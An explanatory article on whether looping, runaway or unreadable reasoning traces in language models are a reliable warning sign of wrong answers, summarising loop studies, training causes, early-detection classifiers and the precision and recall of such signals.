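# Are degenerate reasoning traces a usable warning sign of model failure?

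## What is a reasoning trace, and how is a warning sign judged?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it gives an answer. This working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Most traces restate the problem, attempt a solution, check it, and sometimes try again. Some are visibly disordered, or degenerate. They repeat a sentence hundreds of times, run on until they reach a length limit, switch back and forth between two answers, or turn into gibberish. How well a degenerate trace warns of a wrong answer depends on how often the two occur together, which can be measured with the same statistics used to evaluate medical tests.

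### How a model comes to write a trace

Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities used in the draw. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. At any other positive temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For example, if the only two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, these become 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token.

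A model can answer without a reasoning trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two answers to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a trace answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

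The Chinese company DeepSeek described one way to train such a system in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a model that had learned to continue ordinary text and applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program rewarded a response if its final answer matched the known answer or, for code, passed a set of tests. It gave a further reward for putting the trace and answer in the right format. The algorithm then scored each response by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then updates the model to make the right responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

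The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, so a trace that wandered and contradicted itself but reached the right number earned as much as a clean derivation. Accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the traces grew longer. But the model, R1-Zero, also wrote traces that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, the team added example traces in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Training on written examples followed by reinforcement learning is now the dominant method, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

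Many smaller models learn to write reasoning traces through distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate text that a larger "teacher" model has written. DeepSeek produced several small reasoning models this way, with R1 as the teacher.

The token budget is the maximum length of text a model may write before the software cuts it off. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's responses at 32,768 tokens for most of its training and then at 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped when the cap rose. Customers of commercial models, such as OpenAI's, can set their own cap. OpenAI hides the trace from developers but bills them for its tokens, according to its guide *Reasoning models*. If the budget is tight, the model can use all of it on the trace and return a blank reply, as a user reported on OpenAI's forum in *Responses API* (2026).

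Hidden traces also limit who can use a warning sign. A customer may notice from the bill that a trace was long, but only the company can see whether it contained a loop. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) points out that R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model with public traces. This helps explain why so much of the research concerns R1 and related models.

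### What disorder looks like

The examples in this table are invented. They all use the same problem, which is to find the length of a train journey that starts at 9:40 and ends at 13:15. The correct answer is 3 hours 35 minutes.

| Kind of trace | What marks it | Invented specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | The same text, or the same idea in new words, returns without progress | "From 9:40 to 13:40 is four hours. Wait, let me check. From 9:40 to 13:40 is four hours. Wait, let me check. From 9:40 to…" |
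| Runaway trace | The trace uses up its token budget without reaching an answer | "Or I could go by way of noon. Or turn it all into minutes. Or perhaps the stations are in different time zones. Suppose the first is in Lisbon, then" (the text stops here) |
| Unstable trace | The trace keeps switching answers, contradicting itself or abandoning approaches | "So 3 hours 35. No, 4 hours 25. Hmm, the minutes go the other way, 3 hours 35. Actually 4 hours 25." |
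| Unreadable trace | Nonsense words, stray characters or private jargon defeat the reader | "40 wrap 15, snib the carry-hour, 时 back-25 overshine, marn 3·35." |
| Coherent failure | An orderly, readable trace holds a wrong answer or an unsound argument | "From 9:40 to 13:40 is four hours. The train arrives 15 minutes before that, so the journey takes 3 hours 45 minutes." |

The table includes coherent failure, which is not a form of degenerate trace, because a warning sign based on disorder cannot catch it.

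In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word-pieces appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the small distilled model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to AIME problems, while its teacher looped in 4%. Raising the temperature removed most of the looping, but the student's traces remained longer than the teacher's. The team suspects that imperfect learning is a key cause of the looping.

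Their rule catches verbatim repetition but can miss a loop that changes its wording. In one of their examples, the small model had to sort 12 letters into pairs. It derived the same fact about the pairs over and over in different words, and only later began repeating one statement. A counter of identical phrases would have detected the loop late.

Revisiting earlier steps is not in itself a defect, since good traces do it too. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "effective reflection" only for a limited number of corrections that contribute to the solution. Reflection becomes excessive when the model keeps reconsidering after it has stopped making useful progress. In a persistent loop, the model repeats identical content until it has used up its budget. A persistent loop is easy to spot, but effective and excessive reflection are much harder to tell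 apart while the trace is still running, because the difference depends on whether the next check would have found something.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a runaway trace from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must combine given numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. With a target of 168, the model tried and rejected one split after another (58 + 110, 37 + 131, 15 + 153) and was still going when it hit a limit of 32,000 tokens. Such traces are much more common in some versions of a model than in others. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two Nvidia models, shows this on one banking task, where an output limit cut off 20.9% of runs before a late training step and 0.3% after it. The developers found loops in 153 of 776 runs before the step and in a single run afterwards.

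The kinds of degenerate trace overlap a good deal. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) compares the 50 AIME traces that scored highest on a measure of degeneration with the 50 that scored lowest. The high scorers switched answers far more often and were much longer, more repetitive and less often correct. An unstable trace may well also be a loop and end as a runaway.

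Unreadable text has several causes. R1-Zero mixed languages because its training did not reward readability. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7 in R1's final stage of training because higher values produced incoherent text. Marjanović and colleagues saw R1 produce nonsense when its input or its own trace grew too long.

Some failed reasoning traces look coherent. Guan and colleagues sorted failed traces from Countdown, a number puzzle, into three groups. Depending on the puzzle's difficulty, 57–68% were "specious", meaning that they seemed coherent but contained a subtle error. In one, the model used the number 6 twice, against the rules, then checked its work and wrote that it had used every number once. Another 30–40% of the failed traces kept proposing new attempts without end, and plain repetition fell from 13% to 2% as the puzzles got harder. The proportions could be quite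 different outside this one artificial puzzle. On Countdown, though, a monitor (a person or model that reads traces for signs of trouble) would miss more than half of the failures if it looked only for endless or repetitive text.

### Two meanings of failure

So far "failure" has mostly meant a wrong final answer. It can also mean an unsound argument, which can occur even when the answer is right. Suppose a trace for the train problem runs: "From 9:40 to 12:40 is four hours. The train arrives 25 minutes before that, so the journey takes 3 hours 35 minutes." Both steps are false, but the answer is right. In a milder case from a real system, the trace for the riddle reached "coffee bean" after including the false claim that a candle gets ground down as it burns.

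Whether failure should mean a wrong answer or unsound reasoning depends on the use. Someone who wants an arrival time can accept a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, but someone who wants a mathematical proof needs the argument itself to be sound. Experiments mostly score the final answer, because a program can check it easily, so their results are weak evidence about whether the steps are sound.

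The distinction also affects how to count awkward cases. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) shows a model, damaged by removing some of its neurons, that finishes its reasoning, gives the correct answer and then falls into a loop. The loop is a false alarm, at least about the answer. A runaway trace, by contrast, contains no answer, so a test that requires one automatically marks it as a failure, which makes the warning sign and the failure the same event.

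Faithfulness and monitorability are also separate questions. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability, the subject of *Monitoring Monitorability*, is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the available evidence.

### Measuring a warning sign

A sign that is either present or absent, such as a loop, can be judged by three measures on a set of tasks with known answers. Recall is the share of failures in which the sign appears. The false-alarm rate is the share of successes in which it appears. Precision is the share of cases with the sign that are failures, which is what someone looking at a warning wants to know.

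Precision depends on how often the model fails in the first place. Write r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the model's error rate. Out of all tasks, a fraction rb are failures with a warning and a fraction f(1 − b) are successes with a warning, so

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of failures and 5% of successes. Here are its results over 1,000 tasks for a model that fails on 40% of them and for a better model that fails on 4%.

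| | Model errs on 40% | Model errs on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 40 |
| Wrong answers with a warning | 240 | 24 |
| Right answers with a warning | 30 | 48 |
| Precision | 240 of 270, about 89% | 24 of 72, about 33% |
| Wrong answers among tasks without a warning | 160 of 730, about 22% | 16 of 928, about 2% |

The sign is equally sensitive in both columns, but two-thirds of its warnings are false for the better model. With these values of r and f, most warnings are false when the error rate is below about 7.7%. To restore 89% precision on the better model, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.3%.

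Other common measures hide this effect. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successes that raise no warning. Here it is (60% + 95%) / 2, or 77.5%, for both models. Researchers use it because a sign that never goes off can still score high on ordinary accuracy. On the better model, a monitor that always predicts success is right 96% of the time, while the sign in the table is right only 93.6% of the time.

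The usual measure for a graded signal, such as the length of a trace, is AUROC. It is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For a yes-or-no sign, AUROC equals balanced accuracy if ties count as half. Neither measure depends on b, so both are convenient for comparing experiments but are a poor guide to how many warnings will be false in use. To act on a graded signal, someone also has to choose a threshold. Lowering it raises recall but also causes more false alarms.

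The worked example holds r and f fixed while the model improves. In practice they probably change too, since new training can remove one kind of failure and leave another, as it did with Nemotron's loops. Both have to come from experiments, which need to measure how often the answer is wrong when the sign appears and how often the sign appears when the answer is wrong. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. On the Countdown failures that Guan and colleagues sorted, even a perfect detector of endless and repetitive traces would have a recall of only 32–43%, however rarely it raised a false alarm.

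## Why do reasoning models loop or run on without finishing?

Loops tend to start where a model cannot work out the next step but can always take an easy one, such as restating the problem or rechecking a line. Whether it then gets stuck depends on its training and the sampling temperature. Earlier models such as GPT-2 also wrote repetitive text at low temperatures, as Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2020 (cited by Pipis and colleagues).

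### Loops on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a budget of about 30,000 tokens. Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping fell as the temperature rose.

The team tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model distilled from R1, and the smaller ones looped more. With greedy decoding, the version with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) looped in 76% of responses, the 7-billion version in 49% and the 32-billion version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop only as often as the teacher, so this gap suggests that the student failed to learn something.

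Most models looped more on harder problems. The team ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared looping at temperature 0 on the hardest 20 and the easiest 20. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hard problems and 13% to the easy ones. But Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easy problems, probably because they reached an answer more often. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated a line such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until the budget ran out.

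These rates depend on the counting rule. When the team loosened it from 30 tokens repeated 20 times to 10 tokens repeated 10 times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they read were harmless, such as an algebraic expression the model needed many times. Smaller models still looped more under the looser rule, and they also looped more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

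### A hard step beside an easy one

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that imperfect learning causes loops. They call one risk aversion, though it requires only that a model cannot tell similar situations apart, not that it has a preference for safety.

Suppose the training data contain n kinds of situation, all equally common. Each has its own correct next step, which the data take with probability 1 − p. With probability p, the data take an easy step instead, such as restating a known fact, and the easy step is the same in every situation. Now suppose the model cannot distinguish the situations. It has to use one set of probabilities for all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the n hard ones. Training minimises the average loss

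−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n)(log q₁ + … + log qₙ),

and the minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n for each hard step. The easy step keeps its full probability, while the hard steps have to share theirs.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step has probability 0.3 and each hard step has probability 0.7/5 = 0.14. The correct step is more common in the data, by 0.7 to 0.3, but greedy decoding picks the easy one. If the easy step leads back to the same situation, the model repeats it forever. Three indistinguishable situations are enough to cause this, because 0.7/3 is less than 0.3.

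To see whether a real network behaves this way, the team trained a small one, with about 85 million parameters, to find a path through a maze. The start led to a hub with five branches, one of which ended at the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back was easy to learn, but choosing the right branch was hard. With greedy decoding, the network often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of mazes, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the team shortened the branches, which made the right choice easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared.

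Raising the temperature breaks such loops without teaching the model which step is correct. In the example with five situations, raising it from 0.2 to 1 lowers the chance of the easy step from 90% to 30%. But the correct step still has only a 14% chance at temperature 1, compared with 70% in the training data, so the model escapes the loop and then wanders. In a version of the maze whose training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, the network's walks at temperature 1 were 2.74 times as long as a perfect learner's, and it reached the goal about 72% of the time. This probably helps explain why small distilled models write such long traces even at temperatures where they rarely loop.

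The same pattern appears in the trace about sorting 12 letters into pairs. The team cut OpenThinker3-1.5B's trace where its final loop began, then had the student and teacher models each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, used as a judge, found a useful new idea in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's.

### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the maze, each training walk took one of the five branches at random, returned to the start if the branch was wrong, and then took a random branch again. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 20%. The trained network's probabilities were off by around 5 percentage points either way, and its top choice stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits to the start. Greedy decoding always takes the top choice, so the network often looped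 through the same wrong branch and reached the goal only 44% of the time.

Raising the temperature fixed the looping here. Accuracy rose to about 99% at the positive temperatures tested, and at temperature 1 the walks were no longer than necessary. Training on walks that favoured unvisited branches also removed the loops, even with greedy decoding.

OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again. It eventually escaped, then fell into another loop while listing sums of three digits. When the team gave the teacher the student's text up to that later loop, the teacher also looped in all five greedy continuations. The repetition in that text may have misled the stronger model.

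A loop also becomes more likely to continue the longer it runs. In two traces the team examined closely, the probability of the most likely next token climbed towards 1 as the repetition continued. They reproduced the effect in the maze by making one training walk in a thousand an endless loop. These loops were too rare to change how the network began its walks, but after a few repetitions the network became almost certain to keep repeating.

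### Do larger models loop less?

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built LoopBench, a test set designed to provoke loops. It has 700 tasks, 100 of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are long calculations (square roots, long division and Newton's method) to as many as several hundred decimal places. The other four are puzzles that require careful bookkeeping, such as the Tower of Hanoi and riddles about liars and truth-tellers. The model is instructed to show every step.

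LoopBench distinguishes numerical loops, in which a block of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences recur. At temperature 0.6, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 looped on 62% of the benchmark's tasks, mostly in statement loops. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning mode on and default settings, looped on 4.7%, almost always in numerical loops. The distilled model looped on only 6.7% of AIME 2025 problems, so the LoopBench rates are weak evidence of how often loops occur in ordinary use.

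Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, while numerical loops were common in all types of model. Pipis and colleagues also found that their reasoning models looped more than the non-reasoning counterparts. They suggest that models learn from reasoning traces to restate and backtrack, which gives them more easy steps to repeat.

Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between a model's size and its tendency to loop, and so disagree with Pipis and colleagues. Separating the two kinds of loop resolves much of this conflict. In this table, the AIME rates come from Pipis and colleagues and the LoopBench rates from Duan and colleagues.

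| Model | AIME loops, temperature 0 | LoopBench statement loops, temperature 0.6 | LoopBench numerical loops, temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% | not tested | not tested |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 49% | 45% | 17% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | not tested | 37% | 19% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3, 8B | not tested | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen3, 14B | not tested | 5% | 22% |
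| Qwen3, 32B | not tested | 4% | 26% |

Within each family, statement loops become rarer as the models grow. Numerical loops do not, and in Qwen3 they become more common, so the total hardly changes with size. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also supports the link between larger models and fewer loops of reasoning. In failed AIME 2025 traces, larger models less often resumed from a point they had already found to be wrong.

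Across model families, differences in training can outweigh a large difference in size. The smallest Qwen3 model in the table has far fewer statement loops than the largest R1-distilled model, which is four times its size. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1 had a rate of only 6%. These results fit the view that loops come from errors in learning.

### From circling ideas to repeated text

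Duan and colleagues also looked at what changes inside a model when a loop begins. One measure was entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and zero when a single token has all of it. Entropy fluctuated during normal reasoning and collapsed towards zero when a loop began.

The team represented each sentence by the model's average internal activity while writing it, and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. Before any sentence recurred verbatim, the trace was already cycling through the same few clusters, repeating ideas in different words. Words such as "Wait" and "But" also became more frequent in this phase. In one trace, Qwen3-32B found two valid solutions to a riddle, assumed there should be only one, and kept searching for its mistake. It ended by repeating the same passage about being at a loss.

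The team attributes the persistence of loops to attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Most of the weight falls on the very start of the text and on the most recent tokens. When the recent tokens are repeats, the model draws mainly on them, which makes another repeat more likely.

Zhang and colleagues measured attention in five models to try to distinguish useful reflection from uncontrolled reflection. They labelled whole traces, regardless of whether the answer was right. They set the cutoff between effective and excessive reflection at five episodes of reconsideration. They labelled a trace a persistent loop only if it hit the length limit and its most common short phrase was at least twice as dominant as in normal traces.

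They then compared how a model distributed attention over the same words in the question and in its own trace. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity in a 14-billion-parameter R1-distilled model averaged 0.71 for effective reflection, 0.39 for persistent loops and 0.12 for excessive reflection. But loops in GLM-4.7-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored 0.75. Pushing attention back towards its normal pattern cut the average loop rate across the five models from 37% to 27%. Attention therefore seems to help sustain loops, but most loops remained after the correction.

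### Predicting a loop before it starts

If ideas circle before words repeat, a monitor might be able to raise an alarm early. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to score each sentence by how much the model's internal activity resembled a loop. They then added the scores up with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. If xᵢ is the score of sentence i and r is the average score in normal traces, the running total is

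Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r).

The total rises when scores are above normal and falls when they are below, but it never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold h for several sentences in a row. With r = 0.2, h = 1 and a required run of three sentences, scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9 give totals of 0, 0.7, 0.5, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.6, so the alarm sounds at the sixth sentence. The high score at the second sentence does not trigger the alarm by itself.

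Across eight models, the method caught 64–76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, on average roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also falsely flagged 24–34% of normal traces. The test used about equal numbers of looping and normal traces, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be if loops were rarer. For the 14-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, the method caught 76% of loops and falsely flagged 28% of normal traces. At those rates, if 5% of traces in ordinary use looped, only one alarm in eight would be followed by a loop.

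In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) point out that Duan's team gave credit only for early alarms but tuned the alarm threshold for detecting loops. In their own test, De Negri's team set the false-alarm rate in advance at about 5% of normal responses. They sampled responses without reasoning traces from three ordinary chat models and kept loops at their natural frequency of a few percent. The starting point of each loop in the test data was then checked by hand.

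A rule that checked only whether a response had hit the length limit detected loops with an AUROC of about 0.999, but it could not give advance warning because it fired only after the model had reached that limit. A classifier reading the model's internal activity gave its first alarm before the loop in 66% of cases for Apertus, 59% for Llama and 26% for Mistral. Alarms at random moments would have come before the loop in 25%, 34% and 17% of cases, respectively. On question sources absent from the training data, the classifier's rates fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

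No rule that used only the visible text or the model's confidence was much better than random at giving an early alarm. The models in this study were small and did not write reasoning traces, so the result may not apply to the long run of "Wait" and "But" that precedes a loop in a reasoning model. Even so, a reader who sees only the text may not be able to predict a loop before the repetition starts.

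Zhang and colleagues found longer lead times in reasoning models. On questions with a missing premise, their classifier put the chance of uncontrolled reasoning above 50% after about 450 tokens on average, while repetition began near token 4,450. These figures cover only traces that went wrong, on inputs chosen to cause trouble, so they do not show how many ordinary traces the classifier would also flag.

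Predicting a loop early is mainly useful for saving computation, since an operator can stop the run or try again. Someone deciding whether to trust a finished response can check it for a loop afterwards. Duan and colleagues also tried to rescue runs by inserting an instruction to conclude. The 7-billion-parameter model finished its reasoning in 88% of statement-loop cases with early detection, compared with 80% when the intervention came later. They counted whether the reasoning ended, not whether the answer was right.

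### Loops in models released in 2026

Newer open models still loop. *ExpConCAD* (2026) describes a system that turns written descriptions of shapes into computer-aided designs. When the system ran on Qwen3.5-27B, 8.5–10% of tasks ended in repetition that filled the model's entire context, and this happened more often on difficult tasks. It never happened with GPT-5. On inputs that tend to cause loops, Zhang and colleagues recorded loop rates of 29% for Qwen3.6-27B and 37% for GLM-4.7-Flash, but they describe spontaneous loops as relatively rare.

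Google's Gemma 4 models can loop when a question asks for a long list of facts. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues asked the smallest model to list the 88 constellations with reasoning off, and it looped in 7 of 8 attempts. In one list, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". The larger 31-billion-parameter model also looped in 5 of 8 attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* with reasoning on, but in none with it off.

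With a longer budget, the two larger models were prone to what the team calls doom looping, in which the model spends thousands of tokens revisiting and rephrasing a fact it cannot recall. Such a trace may never repeat the same text exactly.

### What a loop is evidence of

A loop can indicate that the problem is hard. With greedy decoding, about 80% of OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops would occur on hard problems if hard and easy problems were equally common (51 out of 51 + 13). The same inference would fail for the Phi-4 models, which looped more on easy problems and often after finding an answer. It therefore matters whether a loop begins before or after the model has committed to an answer.

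A false premise that someone has put in the question can also make a model run on. Zhang and colleagues asked GLM-4.7-Flash why a bag of sweets weighed 1,937 grams, when the figures in the question added up to 2,600. The model correctly calculated 2,600 early on, then kept inventing explanations for the mismatch, such as miscopied numbers. It eventually stopped without falling into a verbatim loop.

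Poor training is another cause, and developers can often reduce it. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a modified 27-billion-parameter model whose share of bad samples, which included repetition and runs that hit the length limit, fell from 11.9% to 0.2% with further training. But its accuracy on a set of simple mathematics problems initially fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and an extra training stage raised it only to 92.7%.

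Decoding settings can hide loops as well as cause them. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that the model has already used. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a strong penalty stopped some loops in one Gemma 4 model but damaged text where repetition was necessary. On one programming task, 22 of 30 responses ran to the length limit with increasingly broken code, because the penalty made the model less likely to reuse ordinary commands that the program needed more than once.

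The precision and recall of loops as a warning sign therefore depend on the model, its settings and the rule for counting loops, and need to be measured again when any of these changes. A fall in the loop rate is also weak evidence that a model has improved. When Lazaridis and colleagues edited a small number of components inside the Gemma 4 models, detected loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses to prompts and random seeds they had not used to choose the edits, but the edits did not supply any of the missing facts.

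## Does a long or unfinished trace mean a wrong answer?

An unfinished trace is strong evidence of failure in some small distilled models. But when a model almost always finishes, nearly all its errors occur in finished traces, so checking for unfinished ones won't catch them. Among finished traces, longer ones tend to lead to wrong answers more often, but the strength of this relationship depends on the model and the kind of question.

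### Runs that never finish

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 offers the clearest case. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, gave it 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, with greedy decoding and a limit of 10,000 tokens. They ran the whole set twice. In the second run, 62.0% of the traces finished. The model was right in 90.3% of those cases and in 6.6% of the others, which corresponds to these counts:

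| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 112 | 12 | 124 |
| Unfinished | 5 | 71 | 76 |
| Total | 117 | 83 | 200 |

As a warning sign of a wrong answer, an unfinished trace has a precision of 93% (71 of 76) and a recall of 86% (71 of 83). It falsely flags 4% of right answers (5 of 117). In the first run, where 56.5% of the traces finished, precision was 89% and recall was 95%. Both runs used the same problems and settings, and greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the gap between them probably comes from tiny rounding differences that made some traces diverge.

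The precision is partly due to the scoring, which could count an unfinished trace as right only if the program found a boxed answer or a phrase such as "the answer is" in the text. The recall is more informative because it depends on how rarely finished traces were wrong. On the 30 AIME problems from 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, all 11 finished traces were right and all 19 unfinished ones were wrong.

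The settings also made runaway traces more likely, since this model often loops with greedy decoding, which DeepSeek advises against. Some traces might have finished if allowed more than 10,000 tokens. Still, *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reports a similar split between quick finishes and very long traces. A distilled model finished 22 of 50 competition problems within 750 tokens, while 11 of its traces ran past 4,000.

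Oladri's team also tried to predict early which traces would never finish. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity at token 50 reached an AUROC of 0.615. Another, which used only repetition, length and the spread of the next-token probabilities, reached 0.541. At token 150, the best of the model's 28 layers gave 0.608. Over nine positions, using the internal activity improved the AUROC by 0.035 on average (p = 0.063, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time).

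Even these modest scores are probably too high, because the team chose the best layer using the same data it reported results on and replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. At 0.61, the classifier ranks a run that will fail above one that will succeed about six times in ten, which is too unreliable for deciding which runs to stop.

### Models that nearly always finish

A sign that rarely appears cannot catch many errors. Write u for the share of runs that do not finish, p for the precision of the sign and b for the model's error rate. Unfinished wrong runs then make up a fraction pu of all runs, so

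recall = pu / b.

In the second AIME run, recall is 0.934 × 0.38 / 0.415, or about 86%. Recall cannot exceed u/b, even if the sign is always right when it appears (p = 1).

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives the figures needed to calculate this ceiling for Qwen3-32B. The model answered each question eight times at temperature 0.6, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table covers the AIME and four other tests: AMC, an easier mathematics contest; MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems; GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science; and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects.

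| Test | Runs that hit the limit | Wrong answers | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 7.9% | 23.8% | 33% |
| AMC | 1.7% | 6.8% | 24% |
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 4.1% | 9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.2% | 30.8% | 0.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.04% | 12.6% | 0.3% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the model was wrong in about 488 of 1,584 runs, but only 3 runs hit the length limit, so at least 485 wrong answers came with a finished trace. Unfinished traces could flag the largest share of errors on the AIME, where the model writes its longest traces, but even there they would miss two-thirds of them.

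Unfinished runs are also uncommon in newer models. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), whose tests include DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash, reports that 413 of 15,385 runs, or 2.7%, stopped at the length limit. After reruns with a limit of 64,000 tokens, only 67 runs still lacked a valid answer. The models could therefore at least reach an answer on most of the questions that had produced an unfinished trace.

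### When the limit is too low

An unfinished trace may reflect the token budget more than the model. *Same question, different history* (2026) tested several models under a fixed output limit. GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in about 23% of cases and MiniMax-M2.7 in about 80%, because both often used up the limit on their traces. The rates rose to about 95% and 99%, respectively, after the researchers switched off reasoning for both models and raised MiniMax's limit.

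A small change in the limit can also change accuracy a lot. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 gained 39.7 percentage points of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, when the limit was raised from 256 to 512 tokens. By contrast, Oladri and colleagues found that their distilled Qwen model came within 5% of its full accuracy on GSM8K with only 256 tokens of reasoning.

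The two results are compatible. Oladri's team forced the trace to close at token 256 and then let the model write its answer, with up to 10,000 tokens in total. The model could continue calculating in the answer. In *The Coupling Tax*, the trace and the answer shared one budget, so a long trace left no room for an answer.

For this reason, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends counting the runs that hit the limit before trusting any accuracy score. Raising the limit does not always help, though. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes responses in which a further-trained Olmo-3-7B stopped writing before closing the trace, even though it had not reached the limit. The paper classifies these as structural failures and does not claim that the partial reasoning was wrong.

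### Are wrong answers longer?

A missing answer is obvious without a warning sign, so trace length would be more useful if it predicted wrong answers among the runs that finish. Length is also easy to measure, even when the company hides the trace.

Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, note that many methods for estimating a model's uncertainty implicitly rely on this link, so they also evaluate their own method while controlling for length. But the link is imperfect, since a long trace can lead to a right answer and a short one to a wrong answer.

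Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested six reasoning models on ten sets of questions, mostly about knowledge. For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of trace length ranged from 0.62 to 0.81 across the sets, with an average of 0.73. Althoubi reports a range of 0.62 to 0.79 across these reasoning models, compared with 0.56 to 0.60 for the models before reasoning training. Length did about as well as asking a model to state its confidence. For the larger models, adding the two signals worked best in 110 of 120 comparisons.

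With an AUROC of 0.73, a warning based on trace length can miss most wrong answers and still raise many false alarms. Suppose the lengths of right and wrong traces, on a suitable scale, follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 5% of right answers would then catch only about 22% of wrong ones. If the model errs on 20% of questions, about half of the warnings would be false. With an AUROC of 0.93, a threshold with the same false-alarm rate would catch about 67% of wrong answers.

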